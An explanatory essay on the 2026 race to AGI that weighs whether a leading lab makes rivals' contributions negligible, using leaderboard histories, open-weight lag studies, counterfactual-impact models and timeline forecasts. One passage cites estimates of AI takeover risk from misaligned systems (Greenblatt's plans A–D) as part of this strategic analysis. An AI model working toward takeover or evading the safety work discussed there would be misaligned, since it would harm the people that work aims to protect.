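# Does One Laboratory's Lead in the Race to AGI Make Other Developers' Contributions Negligible?

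## What is the race to AGI, and who is in it?

The race to AGI is the competition among AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A dozen or so companies, most of them American or Chinese, train models large and general enough to compete. At any moment one of them has the most capable model, and some people who follow the field conclude that only this company's work matters much, because its rivals' work will have made little difference if it reaches AGI first. Others think that rivals catch up too quickly for one company's lead to matter that much, or that they influence what the winner does with AGI even if they lose.

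### AGI and transformative AI

There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions vary in strictness. OpenAI's *Research*, the index of its publications, describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems". This is easy to satisfy if solving some of those problems is enough, but very hard if the system has to solve all of them. OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" means superb at some tasks and oddly poor at others that look no harder.

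The best public models of November 2026 probably fell short of AGI in the demanding sense of a system that can do nearly all intellectual work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. The six included the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of capability, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. One small employer can't represent the whole economy, and the standard is Epoch's own, but a system that capable should have met it.

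"Transformative AI", which people often treat as a synonym for AGI, means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI describes what a system can do. A system that excelled at biology and chip design but was poor at law might transform the economy without being AGI, and an AGI that was very expensive to run, or that its developer kept to itself, might change little for a while. Anthropic's mission refers to a safe transition through transformative AI, whereas OpenAI's refers to AGI. The distinction matters for any argument about who gets there first, because the first company to build AGI may not be the one whose systems change society most.

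### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, presents Astra as OpenAI's "new frontier model". Such a model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers (called weights or parameters) that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output.

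The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them most of their content. The training program shows the network a huge amount of text, has it guess each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights to make the guesses closer to the real text. The network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning this way, but it still only continues text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to carry out tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader (such as another model or a program that checks whether the code runs) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Developers use similar methods to shape how the model behaves towards its users, which is part of what they call alignment. The announcement of the September model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits it to years of research and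 large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Before and during all this, researchers train many small experimental models, each with a different mix of data or a different network design, and apply only what helped to the large model. Much of a laboratory's know-how consists of the results, including a long list of things that didn't work. AI systems have begun to do some of this research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, and the company compares the model's effect on AI research to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT*, 2026).

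The last stage is deployment, when the developer tests the finished model for dangerous abilities, decides who may use it and sets a price. The developer can release one set of weights in several forms. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone with a paid subscription, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Hindustan Times explained in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A developer can also use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, so the most capable model in existence may not be on sale.

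All these steps use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. It estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as many. Experiments also need compute, as does running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference.

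Inference matters more than it used to because recent models reason at length before they answer. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, a battery of tests run by the measurement firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 65 points, the highest of 74 models at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At a cheaper setting it scored 62, tying with its closest rivals, as thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute someone will pay for when using it. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training, experiments and serving customers.

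### Closed and open weights

Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A developer with closed weights keeps the file on servers it controls. Users send their requests over the internet through an app or an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, raise the price or withdraw the model.

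An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer gives up nearly all of those controls, since it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can keep running the model after its developer loses interest, and they can train it further to improve it at some job or strip out its safeguards. Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, reportedly built its model SWE-2.1 by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a second-hand account in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. "Open-weight" means less than "open-source". Developers often publish the weights without the training data or the full training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't remake it from scratch. Some licences also restrict what users may do with it.

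### The developers in late 2026

The leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, including unreleased models that outsiders know about. Any developer behind it, whether by weeks or years, is a trailing developer.

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have recently led on different measures. After its release in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's model was ahead on software engineering, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and overtook it by five points, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die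 Spitze*. By the end of November GPT-6.2 Astra had drawn level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, thezvi reported, while Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting still led the Artificial Analysis index. So in some weeks the leader depends on the index, and these rankings leave out models the companies have not released.

Second-tier laboratories, including Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, also train large general models but have not recently held the lead. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive work planned by a bigger model, in November at $0.10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text developers charge for). Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much. Second-tier companies are not necessarily short of resources. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used more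 than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, though both figures are speculative.

The best-known open-weight developers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. PYMNTS reported that Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined them in November by publishing the weights of a low-cost model.

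These groups overlap, because "second-tier" describes where a company stands and "open-weight" describes how it distributes its models. Mistral belongs to both, having published the weights of many of its models. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others closed, including Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The leading companies also sometimes publish weights, as Google does with its Gemma models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before its commercial model GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, well below GPT-5's 150.

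### Why people call it a race

Several of these companies have named AGI as a goal, including Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), DeepSeek and OpenAI, which calls building "safe and beneficial AGI" its mission. They also release models quickly. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44. Rapid releases alone would make this an ordinary commercial contest, like the one between phone makers, where the first company to ship a better phone isn't expected to keep its lead permanently.

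The stakes look different to people who expect the first developer of AGI to gain a lead that the others could never close. Because AI research is itself intellectual work, they argue, a company with AGI could set a very large number of copies to designing the next system, which would design the one after it, while its rivals still depended on human researchers. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, uses the word "race" for this effort to build AI that improves itself.

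The value of a head start depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts weeks or months and slow if it lasts years. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when it reaches AGI. In a fast takeoff, it might have systems far beyond human ability before anyone else had AGI. In a slow one, a rival that stayed three months behind would reach AGI while the leader's systems were still only modestly better.

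## When would another developer's contribution be negligible?

A rival that is certain to lose the race might still make the leader hurry, or sell a cheaper model that keeps the leader's prices down after AGI arrives. Its contribution can therefore be negligible for one result and large for another.

### Five things a developer can change

A developer can change who reaches AGI first, either by winning or by helping someone else win. It can change when AGI arrives, by publishing a method that others use or by convincing investors that the field deserves more money. It can change how carefully the winner proceeds, since a company with a rival one month behind may skip tests it would have run with a year's lead. It can change the world AGI arrives in, including which laws are in force and how well banks and hospitals have used earlier models to secure their software. And it can change how people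 share the gains and the power afterwards, because competition makes it harder for a company to set prices or dictate terms to governments.

An open-weight developer two years behind the leader has almost no effect on who builds AGI first, but it may considerably affect what the world is like when AGI arrives if thousands of companies depend on its models. Conversely, a company that builds AGI a week before an otherwise identical rival changes who is first but has very little other effect.

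Who wins matters only if the candidates would do different things with AGI. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions whether today's differences between powerful people would still matter after a singularity, when AI changes the world too much for anyone to foresee the result. For instance, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to imprison possible rebels. This is a guess about motives, and rulers have been cruel for reasons other than fear. If it is right, the leader's contribution is small too, because it would hardly matter who won.

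Only one developer can be first, so coming close doesn't change who won, but developers can be more or less careful. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* favours measures where a little success helps a little, and which can help even if people badly neglect other measures. A trailing developer that got the leader to run one more safety test would have made this kind of contribution.

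### The argument in six premises

To cover all five effects, the case for ignoring everyone but the leader needs six premises:

1. One developer's lead will last until AGI.
2. Research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, will keep that lead or widen it.
3. Other developers can't copy the leader's advances.
4. Other developers can't match the leader's compute.
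5. Arriving first settles what happens afterwards.
6. Other developers don't alter the leader's speed, its care or the world it arrives in.

AI companies have made claims close to the first two. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). Anthropic wrote "companies", so it was predicting a closed group of leaders, and it was raising money to be one of them. In November 2026 the situation was roughly that three companies kept overtaking one another, which would fit that prediction but count against a lasting lead for any one of them.

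The size of a lead also depends on how one measures it. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the trailing developer's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives both for countries, using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By these estimates, the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A leader could therefore pause for safety work for longer than the calendar lag suggests without losing its lead.

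If the lead doesn't last until AGI, another developer may get there first. Even a small chance of that matters more if the winner gets to decide more. Someone who believes the first developer to reach AGI will decide everything therefore has strong reason not to dismiss a rival with a 10% chance of winning, and would have to be very sure of the leader's success before treating any rival as negligible.

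If the leader keeps its lead until it reaches AGI but automating research doesn't preserve that lead afterwards, the others reach AGI before the leader has gone much further. What they do with their own systems then affects how the gains and power are distributed, so their contributions aren't negligible. Their contributions also matter if rivals can copy the leader's methods or match its compute, though a rival may need to do both. A rival with the leader's methods but a tenth of its chips could run far fewer copies of any AGI it built, and one with plenty of chips but none of the methods would have to repeat years of experiments.

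Even if all of this went the leader's way, reaching AGI first might settle little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether the winner could turn its technological lead into a decisive advantage, one large enough to let it dominate everyone else if it chose to. *Winning arms races* imagines that China is a year behind when a rival demonstrates the first AGI, and asks what the winner would do with that year. It could sabotage the Chinese programs, press the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, license its own system to China, or just enjoy rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. The last two options would leave China with AGI of its own. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favour racing overestimate what the winner would gain. If they do, other developers still affect how the gains and power are shared, even if none of them takes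 the lead.

The sixth premise is independent of the other five. A company with a completely secure lead might run ten months of safety tests because it felt safe, or one month because it wrongly believed a rival was close. In the second case, the rival would have changed how carefully the company developed AGI, but not who built it. Some evidence suggests that competition affects care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more readily. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm has more to gain from breaking an agreement to go slowly if its rival takes longer to respond.

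So the conclusion could be false even if the first five premises were all true. Those premises concern who wins and what winning is worth, and a developer can change when AGI arrives, how carefully it is built and what kind of world it arrives in without affecting either.

### Counterfactual contribution and replaceability

A developer's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happens with that developer and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual contribution is fewer than 100 lives.

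Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, define replaceability as how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. Their model of how people assign responsibility simulates alternative versions of events to calculate how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. On this definition, replaceability is a matter of degree, and few people or companies are completely replaceable.

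80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, helped popularise the argument and in 2015 apologised for sometimes oversimplifying it. The argument shows that the surgeon's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large effect is still large. Without the surgeon, the hospital might have failed to fill the post or hired someone worse. The person who would have taken the job is also free to do something useful elsewhere.

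AI developers are at least as hard to replace one for one. If a second-tier laboratory closed, its researchers and chips would go to other developers, perhaps to the leader, extending its lead. Nobody might build what the laboratory had been building, such as a cheap model for a language that the bigger companies neglect. Removing a developer would therefore change the race in ways that are hard to predict.

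*Who Can Say No?* (2026) nevertheless treats a laboratory that stops as completely replaceable. A company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a different answer with a model of three identical laboratories. Each decides what share of its compute to use to make AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

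When all three laboratories race, each spends 50% of its compute on this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two also cut theirs, to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to that same low level would lower it to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

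Most of that improvement comes from Gan's assumption that each laboratory accounts for a third of the danger, so a laboratory that almost stops removes most of its third. On Gan's figures, the probability would fall to about 61% even if the other two carried on at full speed. If all the danger came from whichever developer arrived first, a trailing laboratory would do much less good by stopping, and *Who Can Say No?* would be closer to the truth.

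How the other two laboratories react also depends on the size of the prize. When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. Gan's numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, but they show how much someone has to know before saying that others would have done the same thing anyway.

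Critics of that phrase object that it assumes too much certainty about second-order effects (the reactions an action sets off), which nobody can add up beforehand. Suppose a laboratory releases a strong model, reasoning that a competitor would have released a similar one within three months. The release may persuade investors to fund another company, and it may also make the leader release its next model sooner, which puts pressure on everybody else.

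Some of them could also have the opposite effect. For example, politicians may notice the technology three months earlier and regulate it sooner. Releasing a product three months early also doesn't necessarily bring AGI three months closer, since the research would have continued in the meantime. So the objection is a reason not to be confident that a developer's effect is zero, but it doesn't show that the effect is large, or whether it is good or bad.

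Individual contributions also don't add up to the contribution of a group. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a donor and two organisations that each make a difference of $1 million to effective charities. Together they also make a difference of $1 million, not $3 million, because the group's impact depends on what would have happened without any of them, rather than without just one.

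The opposite mistake is possible with AI developers. Each company's contribution might be negligible by itself even though the group's is not. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, most of its users could switch to models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or Xiaomi. If all five companies stopped, those users would have far fewer strong models to switch to.

### Before and after the winner is known

Many of the developers that lose the race to AGI will turn out to have had no effect on who won. But people have to decide which companies to fund, join or regulate before they know which developers those are. They therefore have to give a rival's 10% chance of winning its full weight, even if the rival later loses, just as a hospital is right to buy a backup generator even if it never loses power.

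Small chances also add up. If the leader has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first and five other developers have 10% each, each of the five will probably lose, but the five together are as likely to win as the leader. It is also uncertain who the leader is when the answer depends on which index is used.

Hindsight is more useful for judging how rivals affected the leader's care. Historians could find out whether the leader dropped a test because a rival was about to release a model, though they would still have to guess what the leader would have done otherwise. Such an effect also remains if the rival loses the race, because the leader still skipped the test.

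### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 10% chance of reaching AGI first. Because the rival is less careful than the leader, AGI would be 10 percentage points more likely to lead to a catastrophe if the rival won than if the leader did. Without the rival, its 10% chance of winning would pass to the leader. The rival's direct effect, through its chance of winning, is therefore to raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point.

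The rival is also close enough to worry the leader, which cuts three months from its safety work. Each lost month makes things 2 points worse. The indirect effect is 3 × 2 = 6 points, and the total is 7. In general:

total effect = (chance of winning × difference if it wins) + (months of safety work lost × harm per month)

Strictly, the leader's lost months matter only if the leader wins, so the indirect effect would fall to 5.4 points. Ignoring that refinement, the rival would need a 60% chance of winning for its direct effect to equal its indirect one. Counting only the harm from the rival's chance of winning would have missed six-sevenths of the total.

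Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different totals. A plus sign means that the rival's presence makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Assumption | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated above | +1 | +6 | +7 |
| The leader ignores the rival | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The rival's victory would be 10 points better than the leader's | −1 | +6 | +5 |
| The leader adds three months of safety work instead of cutting them | +1 | −6 | −5 |
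| An identical rival would take this one's place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is awkward for a laboratory founded to be the careful one. It would do better with AGI than the leader would, but it still makes a catastrophe more likely just by being close behind. In the fourth row, the leader reacts in the opposite way and spends longer on testing, perhaps because customers have begun to compare the two companies' safety records. The rival is still the less careful company, but it now does more good than harm.

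It is uncertain whether a few months of safety work could lower the risk of an AI takeover by several percentage points. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts that risk at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. In one of his intermediate plans, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to make its systems safe. The plans differ in political support as well as in time, so dividing the 68-point difference by the number of months would not show how much each month lowers the risk. But the difference is large enough that a few months could matter.

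With its own illustrative numbers, Gan's model produces a larger indirect effect than the invented one. Adding a third laboratory to the first two raises the share of compute that each spends on capability research from 11% to 50%, and the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The third laboratory is no more careless than the others, and Gan assumes that the total danger at any given research share stays the same as laboratories join, so the whole 22-point increase comes from each laboratory spending a larger share on capability research.

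## How far ahead is the leader, and how long do leads last?

The case for ignoring trailing developers depends on one developer's lead lasting until AGI. No model has held first place for a full year, and most of the recent leaders have held it for weeks. But a developer that loses first place can win it back with its next model, so companies have led for longer than individual models have.

### What a point on Epoch's index means

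A single benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining more than 50 benchmarks. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the models that took several of them. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

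expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise once capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results at once. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

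A point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale has no meaningful zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Points are easier to understand as time. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a point is about 26 days of progress and a seven-point lead is about six months.

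The scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the frontier. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change slightly between editions.

### How often first place changes hands

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

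The top-scoring model changed 17 times up to June, going by the release dates and scores in Epoch's table of September 2026. In nine of those changes, a different developer took the lead, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced one of its own models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever led.

OpenAI was in first place on 86% of the days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, compared with 10% for Anthropic and 3% for Google. Rivals overtook it four times in that period, and each time it regained the lead within 12 weeks. Fable 5 then put Anthropic in front. Only one day matters for who reaches AGI first, and even if OpenAI kept up its record from that period, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that another company was leading on that day.

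OpenAI's hold on first place has since weakened. Anthropic took the lead in June and kept it until September. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading developer up to November, when Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 from September's 166. That would mean three changes in five months, if Globaia counts them in the same way. The eight-point rise equals nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace, but GPT-6.2 Astra matched the new record within weeks.

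Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In an earlier edition of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0, but in the September edition Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Without that change, the lead passed between developers eight times rather than nine. Epoch counts any increase in the record as a change at the top, and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

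Models with the same score can also differ in cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, while Epoch's index had Astra two points ahead. But Astra cost $3.26 per task at its maximum setting, and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A company that can run equally capable AI for less than half the price has an advantage that neither index measures.

Developers can also fall a long way behind and recover. At the end of July 2026, Google's highest-scoring model on Epoch's index was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, with 155 points. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by almost eight points and was also behind Kimi K3, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, which had 157. Three months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index, though the two indexes aren't interchangeable.

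Second-tier laboratories were further behind. The July models from Meta and xAI had scores that the leader first passed seven months earlier. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April, was 16 months behind. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind, so its open-weight developer was closer to the leader than Meta or xAI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, or about seven points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag had been slightly longer since January 2026, at four months or eight points.

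At 14 points a year, however, eight points would take seven months, not four. One reason for the mismatch is that the frontier was moving faster than usual. The record rose from 155 in December 2025 to almost 162 in April 2026, a pace of 18 points a year. Another is that a jump in the frontier widens the capability gap without changing the calendar lag. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by nearly three points on the day of its release in November 2025, which put every open-weight model that much further behind the leader in points. But the date when the frontier had passed each model's level stayed the same, and the lag is measured from that date.

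A third measure is catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to close the gap if the leader stopped improving. The best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, and Kimi K3. At that pace, closing an eight-point gap would take eight months, twice the calendar lag. It might take longer, because open-weight developers learn partly from the closed models they are chasing and would have no new ones to learn from if the leader stopped.

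#### Public and private tests

A comparison of 17 benchmarks estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions the testers keep secret. It divides the scores on each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so if they were the first closed and open-weight models to reach a step, the lag for that step is 4.3 months. The estimates are based on about 110 such measurements.

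The difference probably arises because some developers train their models on tasks very similar to the public test questions, or on the questions themselves, either deliberately or because they are widely available online. If so, the private tests better predict how a model will do on work it hasn't seen before.

Private tests may exaggerate the lag, so eight to ten months may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. The first model to reach a given score may also have been a bit lucky, and closed models have more chances to be lucky because testers usually run more of them.

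#### Hacking and other skills

The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

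GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks. One simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also about seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new.

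AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of the plan. But AGI would have to do long tasks well, so if the lag does grow with task length, scores on short tests make open-weight developers look closer to AGI than they are.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. That is at the top of AISI's range, even though Epoch tested a newer model, GLM-5.3. This may be because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen in April. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking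 than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Epoch found a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so the lag isn't limited to hacking.

#### What counts as catching up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reaches the most optimistic conclusion about open-weight models. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each. They took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview. In the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks using other software), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The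 paper describes the time as halving with each era.

The time fell by less than a third for the second of those pairs, so "halving" overstates the change. The result also depends on what counts as a match. Cloutier and colleagues say that o1-preview's lead lasted until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, because the original R1 was still 12 points behind on their combined score. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the original R1 counts as a match on any test where it reached the same step. o1-preview's lead was therefore 8.5 months by the first method and 4.3 months by the second.

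Frontier developers also release models much more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 120 days between major releases in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. At those rates, a lag of 8.5 months was equal to about two releases, and a lag of 4.8 to six months is now equal to about three. Open-weight developers are therefore fewer months behind the leader than they were, but not fewer releases behind.

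Cloutier and colleagues don't entirely trust their own scores. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because public benchmarks are easy to train for. Fable 5 is five points ahead on Epoch's index.

These methods can't measure a lead that hasn't ended, because they rely on the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched. The results are consistent with a lag of four to ten months, depending on the task, and don't support the idea that closed developers have been pulling away permanently. But they cover a period when people still did most AI research.

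### Models that outsiders can't see

Public scores leave out models that their developers haven't released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model good enough at mathematics to win a gold medal at the field's most prestigious competition. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI planned to wait months before releasing that model.

Labs can finish training a model months before they release it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate the delay for Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February.

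A release delay hides a lead only if it is longer than the rival's delay. If both companies wait four months, the gap the public sees is the real one. But if the leader waits 114 days and an open-weight developer waits 30 (an invented figure), an apparent lag of 120 days is really 204 days. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing at Anthropic and OpenAI explains why open-weight models appear to be catching up, because long delays are not new, and the delay for GPT-4 was longer than the recent one.

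Unreleased models can also make a developer look slower than it is. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and estimated a faster pace of progress than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Outsiders don't know what unreleased models other companies have, so the company with the best public model may not be the leader. Public scores could overstate or understate how far behind a closed rival such as Google is, but they more likely understate the gap for open-weight developers that publish quickly.

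### How many changes of leader the forecasts allow

Whether a lead that lasts a few months could last until AGI depends on how far away AGI is, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years.

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the shortest timelines. According to Globaia's summary, all six forecasters in its November 2026 update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and has research judgment as good as that of the company's best people. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

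As of late July, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively predicted that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028. This means a single system that can pass a set of tests including a Turing test and a school mathematics exam. The forecast was October 2032 on a separate Metaculus question about the first general AI system, which sets harder tests, including directing a robot to assemble a model car.

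The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

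By Globaia's count, first place has passed from one developer to another about once every three months since February 2024. The last column of the table extends that rate from the end of November 2026 to each date.

| Forecast | Expected date | Further changes of leader at the past rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Up to 4 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | About 7 |
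| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | About 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | Over 80 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | Over 90 |

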